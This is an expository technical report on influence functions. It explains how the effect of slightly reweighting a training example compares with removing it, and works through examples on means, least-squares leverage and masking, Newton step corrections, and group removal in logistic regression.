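# Slightly reweighting a training example versus removing it

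## Changing an example's weight slightly and removing it entirely

An influence function is a formula that estimates how a trained model would differ without one of its training examples. Deleting the example and retraining gives the answer directly. This takes a fraction of a second for a small regression, but for a large model it takes as much computation as the original training, and each further example requires another retraining. An influence function uses only the existing model. It gives the rate at which the model changes as the example's weight decreases very slightly, and the user scales up that rate to estimate the effect of removing the example entirely.

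Such estimates have several uses. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used them to trace individual predictions to the training examples behind them and to find mislabeled emails in a spam filter's training data. Statisticians use the same calculation as a substitute for cross-validation that needs less computation. Cross-validation tests a model on data held out of its training. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, add machine unlearning, which means deleting a person's data from a model already trained on it.

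All these uses involve removing examples, but the formula describes an infinitesimal change in weight. How well it approximates removal depends on the model and on how much data is removed. Removing one example out of a million is a small change. But *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang et al., 2019) points out that people often want to know the effect of a whole group, such as everything from one experimental batch or everything one crowdworker wrote, and removing such a group can change the model considerably.

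### Training with weighted examples

A model has parameters, a list of numbers written θ, and training chooses them so as to make another number, the loss, as small as possible. Each training example i contributes one term ℓᵢ(θ) to the loss, and the term is large when the model fits that example badly. Now give every example a weight wᵢ, and let training minimize the weighted sum

w₁ℓ₁(θ) + w₂ℓ₂(θ) + … + wₙℓₙ(θ) + r(θ).

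The last term, r, is an optional penalty on large parameters (a regularizer). It isn't tied to any example, so it has no weight. When every weight is 1, this is ordinary training on n examples. Setting one weight to 0 removes that example, since its loss no longer counts. A weight of 0.99 doesn't correspond to any possible data set, but the minimization still makes sense. We can therefore vary the weight continuously from 1, where the example is included, to 0, where it is removed, and use calculus to study the change.

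Let f be a quantity that depends on the parameters, such as a single coefficient, the model's prediction for some test input, or the loss on that input. The removal effect of an example, or of a group of k examples, is the value of f after retraining without them minus its value before. The removal fraction is α = k/n.

The trained parameters are now a function of the weights, θ(w). *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) gives conditions under which this function has a derivative. Each example's loss must have continuous second derivatives, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, must be invertible. When the trained parameters minimize the loss, an invertible Hessian means that the loss curves upward in every direction around them, so no other minimum lies arbitrarily close. A convex loss with a squared penalty on the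 parameters meets this condition automatically. Neural networks, which may have no unique minimum, need not meet it.

The smoothness condition also matters in practice. Koh and Liang trained a linear support vector machine to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Its loss, the hinge loss, is a straight slope and a flat stretch that meet at a corner. The second derivative is zero on both pieces and does not exist at the corner, so it gives no information about how close an example is to the corner. The influence estimates were considerably too large. When they kept the same trained classifier but computed the estimates from a slightly rounded hinge, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining.

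### Deriving the influence estimate

At a minimum the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. Write gᵢ for the gradient of example i, the vector of first derivatives of ℓᵢ with respect to the parameters. The trained parameters then satisfy

w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ + ∇r = 0,

where ∇r is the gradient of the penalty. The equation holds for every choice of weights, provided that one evaluates the gradients at the parameters θ(w) that go with those weights. Its left side therefore stays at zero as wᵢ changes, and its derivative with respect to wᵢ is zero as well. That derivative has two parts. The term wᵢgᵢ grows at the rate gᵢ because its weight grows. Meanwhile the parameters move, which changes all the gradients together at a rate given by the Hessian H. The two parts must cancel:

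gᵢ + H · dθ/dwᵢ = 0, and so dθ/dwᵢ = −H⁻¹gᵢ.

Removal takes the weight from 1 down to 0, a change of −1. Extending the derivative in a straight line over that distance gives an estimated shift in the parameters of +H⁻¹gᵢ. For a quantity f with gradient ∇f, the chain rule turns this into the influence estimate

∇fᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ,

with everything evaluated at the original trained parameters.

At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero, so removing one leaves an imbalance equal in size to that example's gradient. An example with zero gradient therefore has no influence according to the formula, and in a convex model removing it does change nothing. The inverse Hessian converts the imbalance into a change in the parameters, which must move further to restore the balance where the loss is nearly flat than where it is steeply curved. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as the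 "resistance" of the other training points to the removal. However, the Hessian H also includes the curvature of the removed example, which causes much of the error in the estimate.

For a group, one adds the members' gradients before multiplying by H⁻¹, so the group's estimate is the sum of its members' estimates. This additivity makes influence functions fast to compute. Inverting or factorizing H for a model with p parameters can take on the order of p³ operations, but this is done only once. After that, as Giordano and colleagues note, each new set of weights requires a single matrix-vector multiplication. Additivity holds only if f is the same for every group. It fails for the loss on the removed examples themselves, which Koh and colleagues also study, because f then differs from group to group.

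Published formulas differ in sign and in factors of n. H⁻¹gᵢ is the effect of taking weight away, but statisticians usually give the effect of adding weight, which is −H⁻¹gᵢ. The factor of n depends on whether training minimizes a sum or an average. Koh and Liang minimize the average loss, add ε times the loss of one example, and differentiate with respect to ε. Each example already has weight 1/n in the average, so removal means ε = −1/n, and the estimated shift is (1/n)H̄⁻¹gᵢ, where H̄ is the average Hessian. Since H = nH̄, this equals H⁻¹gᵢ. Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, also starts every weight at 1/n but defines ε as the decrease in one weight, so deletion means ε = +1/n.

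### The path between the two data sets

Let S be a group of k examples, where k may be 1. Give every member of S the weight 1 − t and every other example the weight 1, train to the minimum, and call the result θ(t). Then define

q(t) = f(θ(t)).

At t = 0 all the data are present and at t = 1 the group has gone. The removal effect is q(1) − q(0). The influence estimate is q′(0), the slope at the start of the path, which serves as the change over the whole path because the path has length 1. Koh and colleagues define both quantities in this way. Taylor's theorem then gives the difference between them exactly:

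q(1) − q(0) = q′(0) + ∫₀¹ (1 − t) q″(t) dt.

If q is a straight line, q″ is zero and the estimate is exact. Otherwise, the integral adds up q″ along the path. The factor 1 − t gives early values the most weight because an early change in slope affects the rest of the path. This integral is the linearization error, the part of the gap that comes only from replacing a curved response with a straight line. It is the only error when training has reached the minimum and the Hessian is exact.

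To see where the bending comes from, differentiate the zero-gradient condition again. Giordano, Jordan and Broderick (2019), in *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, do this for arbitrary weights; on the path q it takes two lines. Let g(S) and H(S) be the sums of the gradients and Hessians of the group's members, and let H be the Hessian of the total loss with the weights that apply at t. One differentiation gives Hθ′ = g(S). A second gives

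Hθ″ = 2H(S)θ′ − T[θ′, θ′],

where T is the array of third derivatives of the weighted loss. The chain rule for f adds one more term:

q″ = 2∇fᵀH⁻¹H(S)θ′ − ∇fᵀH⁻¹T[θ′, θ′] + θ′ᵀ(∇²f)θ′.

The H(S) term appears because removing data also removes their curvature. As the group's weight falls, the total loss becomes flatter, so the same gradient imbalance moves the parameters further. The factor 2 reflects a second effect of the same curvature. As the parameters move away from values that fit the group, the group's gradient changes, so each further reduction in its weight creates a different imbalance from the one before.

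The term with T arises because the curvature of the loss varies with the parameters. Even if the removed group contributed no curvature, the curvature of the loss on the remaining data could differ between the old and new parameters. T is zero for a linear model with squared error because the curvature of its loss is the same everywhere.

The ∇²f term comes from the curvature of the measured quantity. It is zero for a coefficient or a linear model's prediction, because both are linear functions of the parameters. A test loss is curved, so it can change nonlinearly with the example's weight even when the parameters change linearly.

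Each of these terms contains θ′ multiplied by H(S) or by θ′ again, so they all shrink quickly when the group is small relative to the data. In their 2018 paper, Giordano and colleagues proved that, under their conditions on the loss, the error in the estimated parameters is at most a constant times δ² if the gradients and Hessians of the removed data, summed and divided by n, never exceed some small number δ. For a fixed number k of removed examples, the worst error over all possible groups falls at least as fast as 1/n, and as fast as 1/n² if no individual gradient or Hessian grows with the data set. In the second case, the estimated shift falls only as 1/n, so the error relative to the shift also tends to zero. The guarantee that the error vanishes applies when the removed fraction tends to zero, not when someone removes a fixed tenth or quarter of the data, however large n is.

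### A mean of ten numbers

The mean is the simplest model for which one can compute everything by hand. Take n numbers x₁, …, xₙ and give each the loss ½(θ − xᵢ)². The total loss is smallest when θ is the mean, x̄. The gradient of example i is x̄ − xᵢ, each example has curvature 1, and so H = n. For a group of k numbers whose own mean is m, the influence estimate is

(k/n)(x̄ − m).

The exact answer takes a line of arithmetic. The remaining numbers sum to nx̄ − km, and dividing by n − k shows that the mean changes by

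(k/(n − k))(x̄ − m).

The removal effect is therefore n/(n − k) times the influence estimate, or 1/(1 − α) times, where α is the fraction removed. With ten numbers, the factor is 1.11 for removing one, 2 for removing five and 10 for removing nine. For the numbers 1 to 10, whose mean is 5.5, the results are as follows.

| Numbers removed | k | Influence estimate | Removal effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
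| 10 | 1 | −0.45 | −0.5 | 1.11 |
| 6 to 10 | 5 | −1.25 | −2.5 | 2 |
| 2 to 10 | 9 | −0.45 | −4.5 | 10 |

The estimate for removing the number 10 is the same as the estimate for removing everything except the number 1. This happens because a group's estimate is the sum of its members' estimates. The ten gradients sum to zero at the mean, so the ten influence estimates do too, and the estimate for any group is minus the estimate for the remaining numbers. Jaeckel proves the general lemma that the influences of all the observations sum to zero when only the relative sizes of the weights matter. The actual effects of removing a group and removing the rest are not generally equal and opposite.

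The estimate gets only the scale of the effect wrong. The direction is always right, and the estimate ranks the effects of removing groups of equal size correctly, because the scaling factor depends on k and not on which numbers are removed. It can misrank groups of different sizes, as the table shows.

Because the loss is quadratic and the measured quantity is the parameter itself, all of the error comes from the curvature lost as weight is removed. With k = 5, for example, the total weight halfway along the path is 7.5 instead of 10, so removing another unit of weight has a correspondingly larger effect.

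How closely the slope matches the removal effect also depends on the path the weights take from the full data to the data without S. In van der Vaart's textbook chapter *Functional Delta Method*, the weights always sum to one, and the influence function is the derivative along a mixture, (1 − t)P + tδₓ, which gives a point x a share t and scales the distribution P by 1 − t. Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, use the same mixture to add an example to a data set of size n, with a share of 1/(n + 1). The mean is exactly linear along any such mixture, so if one mixes the full data with the data that lack S, the slope at the start equals the removal effect and the factor n/(n − k) disappears.

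Multiplying every influence estimate by n/(n − k) corrects the estimates for the mean, because every number contributes the same share of the curvature. In a regression, an example's share, called its leverage, differs from example to example, so no single factor corrects every estimate.

### The Newton step estimate

A more thorough repair is to use the correct curvature from the outset. After the removal, the gradient of the remaining loss at the old parameters is −g(S), and its Hessian there is H − H(S). Newton's method, a standard procedure for finding a minimum, fits a quadratic surface with that gradient and that curvature and jumps to the bottom of it. One jump from the old parameters gives the Newton step estimate of the new ones:

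θ̂ + (H − H(S))⁻¹ g(S),

where θ̂ stands for the parameters trained on all the data. The influence estimate has H⁻¹ in place of (H − H(S))⁻¹ and is otherwise the same. For the mean, the change amounts to dividing by n − k instead of n, which gives the exact answer. The same holds for every quadratic loss, because the fitted surface is then the loss itself. For other losses the Newton step takes full account of the lost curvature at the old parameters, and if one evaluates f at the new parameters, it takes account of the curvature of f as well. Its remaining error involves only third and higher derivatives of the loss, as Koh and colleagues show. They use this to split the gap between the influence estimate and retraining in two: the distance from the influence estimate to the Newton step, and the distance from the Newton step to the retrained model.

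The Newton step uses a Hessian, H(S), that differs from group to group, so each group needs its own inverse. Its estimates also aren't additive, because removing one example changes the curvature used to estimate the effect of removing another. A data set of 1,000 examples contains 499,500 pairs. Influence estimates for all of them come from adding together 1,000 individual estimates, whereas the Newton step needs a different inverse for each pair. Rubinstein and Hopkins give this as the reason the Newton step is rarely used at scale, even though it is often more accurate than influence estimates.

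An intermediate method keeps the single Hessian and adds further terms of the Taylor series. Giordano, Jordan and Broderick derive each term from the earlier ones, reusing the same factorized Hessian. For the mean, with a fraction α of the numbers removed, the series multiplies the influence estimate by 1 + α + α² + …, which sums to the correct factor, 1/(1 − α). The Newton step gives this full sum at once, whereas the series needs more terms as α grows. With half the numbers removed, two terms give a factor of 1.5 and three give 1.75, against a true factor of 2. With nine-tenths removed, it takes 22 terms to reach 90% of the true factor.

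### Origins of the method

Fernholz (1983), in *von Mises Calculus For Statistical Functionals*, credits the idea of differentiating a statistic with respect to the data to von Mises (1947), who treated a statistic as a function of the entire distribution of the observations in *On the Asymptotic Distribution of Differentiable Statistical Functions*. Jaeckel's 1972 Bell Laboratories memorandum began with the jackknife, which estimates the variance of a statistic by omitting each observation in turn. He proposed giving the observation "only slightly less weight" instead, because the limiting case was easier to analyse, and he showed that the two versions yield the same variance for large samples. Today people use the limiting case to approximate omission because it takes less computation. Hampel's 1974 paper made the influence curve a basic tool of robust statistics, the study of estimates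 that a few bad observations cannot spoil. Cook worked on finding influential observations in linear regression in 1977, and Pregibon extended such diagnostics to logistic regression in 1981, using the single Newton step. According to Koh and colleagues, Pregibon had already noticed that influence estimates tend to be too small. Koh and Liang brought the method to modern machine learning in 2017 by computing H⁻¹g without writing out the Hessian, and they tested it on a small neural network as well as on convex models. They left open how to treat larger changes, such as the effect on a model of all the patients from one hospital.

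## Least squares, where removal has an exact formula

Linear regression predicts a number y from a list of inputs x by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding the results, so the prediction is xᵀθ. Least squares chooses the coefficients θ that minimize the sum of squared errors. Because this loss is quadratic, the Newton step estimate is exact, as Rubinstein and Hopkins note. For a single observation, it equals the influence estimate divided by a number between 0 and 1.

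### Removing one observation

Give observation i the loss ½(yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ)² and write eᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ̂ for its residual, the error that the fitted model makes on it. The gradient of this loss is −xᵢeᵢ. Its Hessian is xᵢxᵢᵀ, which doesn't depend on θ, and the total Hessian H is the sum of these matrices over all observations. The influence estimate of the shift in the coefficients is therefore −H⁻¹xᵢeᵢ, and the Newton step puts H − xᵢxᵢᵀ in place of H. To see what difference that makes, multiply the new Hessian by the vector H⁻¹xᵢ:

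(H − xᵢxᵢᵀ)H⁻¹xᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ(xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ) = (1 − hᵢ)xᵢ, with hᵢ = xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ.

It follows that (H − xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹xᵢ is H⁻¹xᵢ divided by 1 − hᵢ. This is a special case of the Sherman–Morrison identity, which updates the inverse of a matrix after a change of this kind:

(H − xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ = H⁻¹ + H⁻¹xᵢxᵢᵀH⁻¹ / (1 − hᵢ).

The exact effect of removing observation i is then

θ̂₋ᵢ − θ̂ = −H⁻¹xᵢeᵢ / (1 − hᵢ),

where θ̂₋ᵢ stands for the coefficients fitted without it. The same division corrects the estimate for any single coefficient and for any prediction, since both are linear in θ.

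The number hᵢ is the observation's leverage. It depends only on the inputs, so even before seeing any y, one can know by what percentage the influence estimate will fall short. The leverages add up to the number of coefficients, so a regression with 10 coefficients and 1,000 observations has an average leverage of 0.01. For an observation with that leverage, the estimate is 1% too small.

The leverage hᵢ of observation i is its share of the loss's curvature along H⁻¹xᵢ, the direction in which the coefficients move when the observation is removed. Removal leaves 1 − hᵢ of the curvature in that direction, so the coefficients must move 1/(1 − hᵢ) times as far as they would if the curvature were unchanged to bring the gradient back to zero. As with the mean, this lost curvature is the only source of error in extrapolating from a slight reweighting to removal.

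The shortfall builds up gradually as the observation's weight falls from 1 to 0. At weight 1 − t, the coefficients move 1/(1 − thᵢ)² times as fast as at the start. Losing curvature flattens the loss and lets the residual grow, and each effect contributes one factor of 1/(1 − thᵢ). The average speed over the whole path is 1/(1 − hᵢ) times the starting speed.

### A distant point with a small influence estimate

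A regression through the origin on the five points x = (1, 1, 1, 1, 4) and y = (1, 1, 1, 1, 8) has a slope of 36/20 = 1.8, where 20 is the Hessian, the sum of the squared x values. The line predicts 7.2 at x = 4, so the last point has a residual of 0.8. Its leverage is 16/20 = 0.8. The influence estimate of its removal is −4 × 0.8/20 = −0.16, but the four remaining points lie exactly on a line of slope 1, so the true change is −0.8. Dividing the estimate by one minus the leverage gives the true change, −0.16/0.2 = −0.8. Halving the last point's weight lowers the slope by only 0.13, and reducing the weight from one half to zero lowers it by the other 0.67.

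All five residuals are 0.8 in size, but the last point differs from the others in its leverage. Each of the other points has leverage 0.05 and an influence estimate of +0.04, compared with a true effect of 0.042.

Moving the last point further out along the line y = 2x makes the estimate worse.

| Last point | Leverage | Influence estimate | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.20 | −0.16 | −0.20 |
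| (2, 4) | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| (4, 8) | 0.80 | −0.16 | −0.80 |
| (10, 20) | 0.96 | −0.037 | −0.96 |
| (40, 80) | 0.998 | −0.0025 | −0.998 |

The more the point determines the slope, the closer the line passes to it and the smaller its residual. The influence estimate is proportional to that residual, so beyond a leverage of one half the estimate falls while the true effect keeps rising. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) prove the general result for a regression without an intercept in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*. An observation's influence estimate tends to zero as its inputs and y grow in fixed proportion, provided the remaining observations determine the fit.

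They also give an example with two coefficients in which the outlier ranks last. The outlier has inputs (λ, 0) and y equal to λ, for some very large λ. The other two observations have inputs (3, 4) and (5, 6), with y equal to 2 and 3. Removing the outlier reverses the sign of the second coefficient, from about −0.31 to 0.5. Yet the outlier's influence estimate for that coefficient is almost zero, while those of the other two observations are about 0.018 in size.

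Influence estimates can therefore correlate highly with the true effects and still be seriously wrong about the most important observation. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that when two observations have different leverages, some choice of y values and test input makes the estimates rank the wrong observation first. Correcting the estimates in least squares takes little extra computation, because the leverages come from the same inverse Hessian.

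### Removing a group

Now remove a group S of k observations. Let X_S be the matrix whose rows are their inputs and e_S the list of their residuals. Define Pᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀH⁻¹xⱼ for every pair of observations, and let P_SS be the k-by-k table of these numbers for the group. The exact effect is

θ̂₋S − θ̂ = −H⁻¹X_Sᵀ(I − P_SS)⁻¹e_S,

where I is the identity matrix. With k = 1 this is the formula for one observation, since P_SS is then just the leverage. Leaving out the factor (I − P_SS)⁻¹ gives the sum of the influence estimates.

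Hu and colleagues derive the formula with the Woodbury identity, which extends Sherman–Morrison to several observations at once. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, start from the condition that the total gradient is zero and subtract the condition for the remaining data. They get −(H − X_SᵀX_S)⁻¹X_Sᵀe_S, which is again the Newton step. The two versions agree, but the Woodbury version inverts a matrix with one row per removed observation, while Konrad and Kuschnig's inverts a matrix with one row per coefficient. The Woodbury version therefore takes less computation for a small group in a large regression.

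The diagonal of P_SS holds the leverages of the removed observations. Hu and colleagues call the off-diagonal entries cross-leverages. If yⱼ rises by one unit, the fitted prediction for observation i rises by Pᵢⱼ, so a cross-leverage measures how much one observation affects the fit at another. To see how it enters the removal effect, let dᵢ be the residual of removed observation i under the model fitted without the group. These new residuals make up the vector (I − P_SS)⁻¹e_S, and for a pair i and j they satisfy

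dᵢ = (eᵢ + Pᵢⱼdⱼ) / (1 − hᵢ).

The division by 1 − hᵢ corrects for observation i's effect on its own prediction, as before. The term Pᵢⱼdⱼ adds the effect of removing j. If the cross-leverage is positive and both residuals have the same sign, each observation had been moving the fit towards the other, so removing both makes each new residual larger than removing that observation alone would.

The matrix factor expands as the series (I − P_SS)⁻¹ = I + P_SS + P_SS² + …, which converges whenever the remaining data still determine the fit. Hu and colleagues show that stopping after each successive term gives exactly the Taylor approximation of the corresponding order. The influence estimate uses only the first term, I. The next term, P_SS, adds the leverages and the direct interactions between pairs. Later terms add longer chains, in which one removed observation affects another through a third.

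For a regression through the origin, the matrix formula collapses to a fraction. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, write the change in slope as the removed part of the gradient divided by the curvature that remains. In this report's sign convention that is

−(sum of xᵢeᵢ over the removed points) / (sum of xᵢ² over the remaining points).

Equivalently, the change is the summed influence estimate divided by 1 minus the summed leverages. The four points at x = 1 in the example above have a summed estimate of +0.16 and a summed leverage of 0.2, so removing all four raises the slope by 0.16/0.8 = 0.2, from 1.8 to 2.

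### How similar points mask each other

Let x = (1, 1, 3, 3) and y = (1, 1, 6, 6), again with a line through the origin. The Hessian is 20 and the slope is 1.9. Each point at x = 3 has a residual of 0.3 and a leverage of 0.45. Removing one of them changes the slope by −0.045/0.55 = −0.082. Removing both leaves only the points at x = 1, and the slope falls to 1, a change of −0.9.

| Points removed | Summed influence | Summed single removals | Removal effect |
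|---|---|---|---|
| One at x = 3 | −0.045 | −0.082 | −0.082 |
| Both at x = 3 | −0.09 | −0.164 | −0.9 |

The figure of −0.164 already includes each point's own leverage; for groups, a sum of this kind is what Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, call rescaled influence. It still misses more than four-fifths of the effect. Since the two points have identical inputs, their cross-leverage is also 0.45, and

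(I − P_SS)⁻¹ has 5.5 on its diagonal and 4.5 off it.

Each new residual is therefore 5.5 × 0.3 + 4.5 × 0.3 = 3, which is correct because a line of slope 1 predicts 3 where the observed value is 6. Keeping only the diagonal of P_SS would give 0.3/0.55 ≈ 0.55.

Removing one point leaves the slope almost unchanged, at 1.82, because its twin is still in the data. The remaining twin now has a leverage of 9/11 = 0.82, and removing it changes the slope by a further −0.82, ten times the effect of the first removal. Each point looks unimportant as long as the other is present, which statisticians call masking. A search for the most damaging group can miss the pair if it scores every observation once against the full data.

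Hu and colleagues show that removing all c identical copies of an observation, each with leverage h, has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one. Here, with c = 2 and h = 0.45, the ratio is 2 × 0.55/0.1 = 11, and it grows without limit as h approaches 1/c. Single removals can also understate the joint effect when the points are not identical. Huang and colleagues consider one point at (λ, λ) and another at (λ, λ + d), with d fixed. As λ grows, the sum of the two single-removal effects tends to zero, while the effect of removing both tends to the difference between a slope of 1 and the slope of the remaining data. Even exact single removals can therefore fail to reveal a pair that the whole result depends on.

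Interactions can also reduce a group's effect. In a regression through the origin, if removing either of two points lowers the slope, removing both always lowers it more than either removal alone, because the removed gradients add up while the remaining curvature shrinks. This need not hold with an intercept. Fit a line to the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0), (3, 0), (4, 0) and (−10, −2). The slope is 0.162. Removing (1, 1) lowers it slightly, to 0.152, and removing (−10, −2) lowers it to −0.1. Removing both gives a slope of 0, so the pair has a smaller effect than the outlier alone. Removing the outlier shifts the average x from 0 to 2, which puts (1, 1) to the left of the average instead of the right. Because the point is above the line, it now lowers the slope instead of raising it. Hu and colleagues call this cancellation. They call the opposite case, in which the group's effect far exceeds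 the sum of its members' effects, amplification.

### When effects add up

The matrix I − P_SS is diagonal when every cross-leverage xᵢᵀH⁻¹xⱼ between different observations in the group is zero. Removing one of these observations then doesn't change the predictions for the others, and the effect of removing the group on any coefficient or prediction is exactly the sum of the single removal effects. For example, suppose a regression fits a separate average for each of several schools. Removing one pupil from each of two schools changes the difference between their averages by the sum of the two single effects. Two pupils from the same school of m pupils have a cross-leverage of 1/m, so their effects don't add exactly. Even when the pupils come from different schools, the influence estimate for a pupil in a school of m pupils is only 1 − 1/m times the actual effect of removal.

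Small cross-leverages don't guarantee additivity for a large group. The mean of 1,000 numbers is a regression in which every x is 1, so every leverage and cross-leverage is only 0.001. But if we remove 500 of the numbers, each interacts with 499 others. Correcting for the individual leverages raises the summed influence estimate by only 0.1%, while the exact change is double the uncorrected sum.

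### When removal leaves the fit undetermined

An observation with leverage 1 supplies all the curvature along its own direction. This happens when a regression gives each country its own coefficient and one country has a single observation. The fit passes through that observation exactly, so its residual is zero and the exact formula becomes zero divided by zero. After removal, the old coefficients still minimize the loss, but that country's coefficient can take any value without changing the loss. The influence estimate is zero, which is correct for the coefficients that the other observations still determine but meaningless for that country's coefficient.

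Removing a group can also leave a coefficient undetermined, even if no member has high leverage. If the country has ten observations and no other inputs distinguish them, each has a leverage of 0.1, and removing all ten leaves the country's coefficient undetermined. In general, this happens when the largest eigenvalue of P_SS is 1, meaning that the group supplies all the curvature along some direction. Konrad and Kuschnig exclude such groups by assuming that the remaining Hessian is invertible.

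A penalty of ½λ‖θ‖² on the coefficients also prevents the problem, because it adds λ to the curvature in every direction, whichever points are removed. The formulas then hold with H + λI in place of H. However, if the remaining data don't determine a coefficient, the penalty alone does. Suppose that four points lie at x = 0 and a fifth at (4, 8), and that λ = 1. The slope is 32/17 = 1.88, and the fifth point has a leverage of 16/17. Without that point the slope is 0, because the penalty is smallest there. The influence estimate of this change is −0.11.

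### Leave-one-out residuals and Cook's distance

Regression software has long used the exact one-point formula. Its simplest application is to predict each observation from a model fitted to all the others. The error of that prediction, the leave-one-out residual, is

yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ̂₋ᵢ = eᵢ / (1 − hᵢ).

One fit therefore gives the results of n separate fits. The sum of the squared leave-one-out residuals is the PRESS statistic, a form of cross-validation that Allen proposed in 1974. In the first example, the last point's residual is 0.8, but its leave-one-out residual is 4, because the line fitted to the other four points has slope 1 and predicts 4, while the observed value is 8. PRESS is 18.8, compared with an ordinary sum of squared residuals of 3.2. The influence estimate of the last point's leave-one-out residual is 0.8 + 4 × 0.16 = 1.44, far below the exact value of 4.

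Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, combined the changes in all the coefficients into one number. Cook's distance for observation i is

Dᵢ = (θ̂₋ᵢ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ̂₋ᵢ − θ̂) / (ps²) = eᵢ²hᵢ / (ps²(1 − hᵢ)²),

where p is the number of coefficients and s² is the estimated variance of the errors, the sum of squared residuals divided by n − p. The Hessian in the middle gives more weight to changes in directions that the data determine precisely. The second expression follows from the exact formula, so the calculation needs no refitting. In the first example s² is 0.8, and the last point has a distance of 16, while each of the others has 0.04, although all five residuals are equally large.

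Cook's distance also measures, in units of ps², how much the fit to the full data worsens when the coefficients are estimated without an observation. Differentiating this quantity at the start of the path gives every observation an influence estimate of zero, as Hu and colleagues point out, because the original coefficients minimize the training loss and its gradient there is zero. One has to calculate the change in the coefficients first and then put it into the quadratic expression.

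Masking also affects Cook's distance, because it is computed by removing one observation at a time. In the second example, each of the two points at x = 3 has a distance of 0.22, well below 1, a common threshold for closer inspection. Applying the same definition to the pair, using the exact group formula for the change in slope, gives a distance of 27.

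## Logistic regression with up to a quarter of the data removed

Logistic regression predicts which of two classes an example belongs to. With the labels written as +1 and −1, it gives the label +1 the probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θᵀx)).

The loss of an example is log(1 + exp(−yθᵀx)), which is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability p. This loss is convex but not quadratic. One example's Hessian is p(1 − p)xxᵀ, and the factor p(1 − p) changes as the parameters move. It is largest, at 1/4, when p is one half, and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The Newton step is therefore no longer exact, and the only way to find the true removal effect is to retrain. Retraining a logistic regression takes so little computation that researchers can do it thousands of times.

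### Removing one image at a time

Koh and Liang tested single removals on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They trained a ten-class logistic regression model, with 7,840 parameters, on 55,000 images. They then estimated how removing each training image would change the loss on one test image that the model misclassified. For each of the 500 training images with the largest estimates, they removed only that image and retrained the model. The estimated and actual changes in the loss matched closely.

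One image is a tiny fraction of this data set, so a linear estimate of the effect of removing it is unlikely to be far off. The check also covers only images chosen using the influence estimates, so it could not have found an image with a small estimate but a large removal effect, like the distant points in least squares.

### 1,700 groups per data set

Koh and colleagues extended their work from removing single examples to removing groups of up to a quarter of the data. They used five data sets and chose λ, the strength of the penalty ½λ‖θ‖², by cross-validation.

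| Data set | Task | Examples | Features | λ/n | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Will a patient return to hospital? | 20,000 | 127 | 0.00022 | 68.2% |
| Enron | Is an email spam? | 4,137 | 3,289 | 0.001 | 96.1% |
| Dogfish | Does a photo show a dog or a fish? | 1,800 | 2,048 | 0.022 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | Which digit is it? | 55,000 | 784 | 0.001 | 92.1% |
| CDR | Does a text say that a chemical causes a disease? | 24,177 | 328 | 0.0001 | 67.4% |

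A random group tends to leave the model much as it was, so they tried to make the estimates fail by choosing groups whose members resemble one another. They took 100 sizes, evenly spaced from 0.25% to 25% of the data, and built one group of each size in each of five ways:

1. examples with similar values of one feature;
2. examples from one cluster, with the clusters based on the features;
3. examples from one cluster, with the clusters based on the gradients;
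4. random examples from one class;
5. random examples from the whole data set.

For the other two kinds of group, Koh and colleagues picked six test examples, three at random and the three with the highest loss. For each one, they drew 100 groups from the training examples with large positive influence on its loss and 100 from those with large negative influence. Each data set has 1,700 groups in total, except MNIST, which has slightly fewer because each digit makes up only about a tenth of the images and a single-class group can't be larger than that.

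They retrained the model once for each group and measured three quantities. The test prediction is θᵀx for a test example, before it is converted into a probability. The test loss is the loss on that example. The self-loss is the total loss on the removed examples, which matters for cross-validation because it shows how much worse a model does on data left out of training.

Spearman's rank correlation between the estimates and the removal effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 across the data sets and the three quantities. This correlation is 1 when the estimates put the groups in exactly the right order, and close to 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The sizes of the effects agreed much less well. The estimates tended to have the right sign but to be too small, sometimes by a wide margin. For groups whose removal lowers the test loss, however, they were not consistently too small.

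### Why the order can be right when the sizes are wrong

A logistic regression with one coefficient shows how both findings can hold at once. Suppose it has no penalty and is fitted to 100 training examples whose only input is 1, half labeled +1 and half labeled −1. The fitted coefficient is 0, every predicted probability is one half, and the Hessian is 100 × 1/4 = 25. Each example labeled +1 has a gradient of −0.5, so the influence estimate for removing k of them is −0.02k. The fitted coefficient is always the logarithm of the number of +1 examples divided by the number of −1 examples, so the true change is log((50 − k)/50).

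For k = 5, 10 and 25, the estimates are −0.1, −0.2 and −0.5, while the true changes are −0.105, −0.223 and −0.693. The shortfall grows from 5% to 28%, but the estimates are still in the correct order. Rank correlation depends only on order, so it can't reveal an error that grows steadily with the size of the effect.

The wide range of group sizes probably raised the correlations, because larger groups tend to have both larger estimates and larger effects, and the largest groups in the study were a hundred times the size of the smallest. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, kept the size fixed. They drew 100 random groups from Dogfish, each containing 30% of the training data, and found that influence estimates still ranked them accurately. However, their reference was the minimum of a substitute objective that discourages changes to the model's parameters and outputs,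 rather than retraining. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) reports that on Iris, a small data set of flower measurements, adding the next Taylor term improved the correlation with retraining most when random groups made up more than a third of the data.

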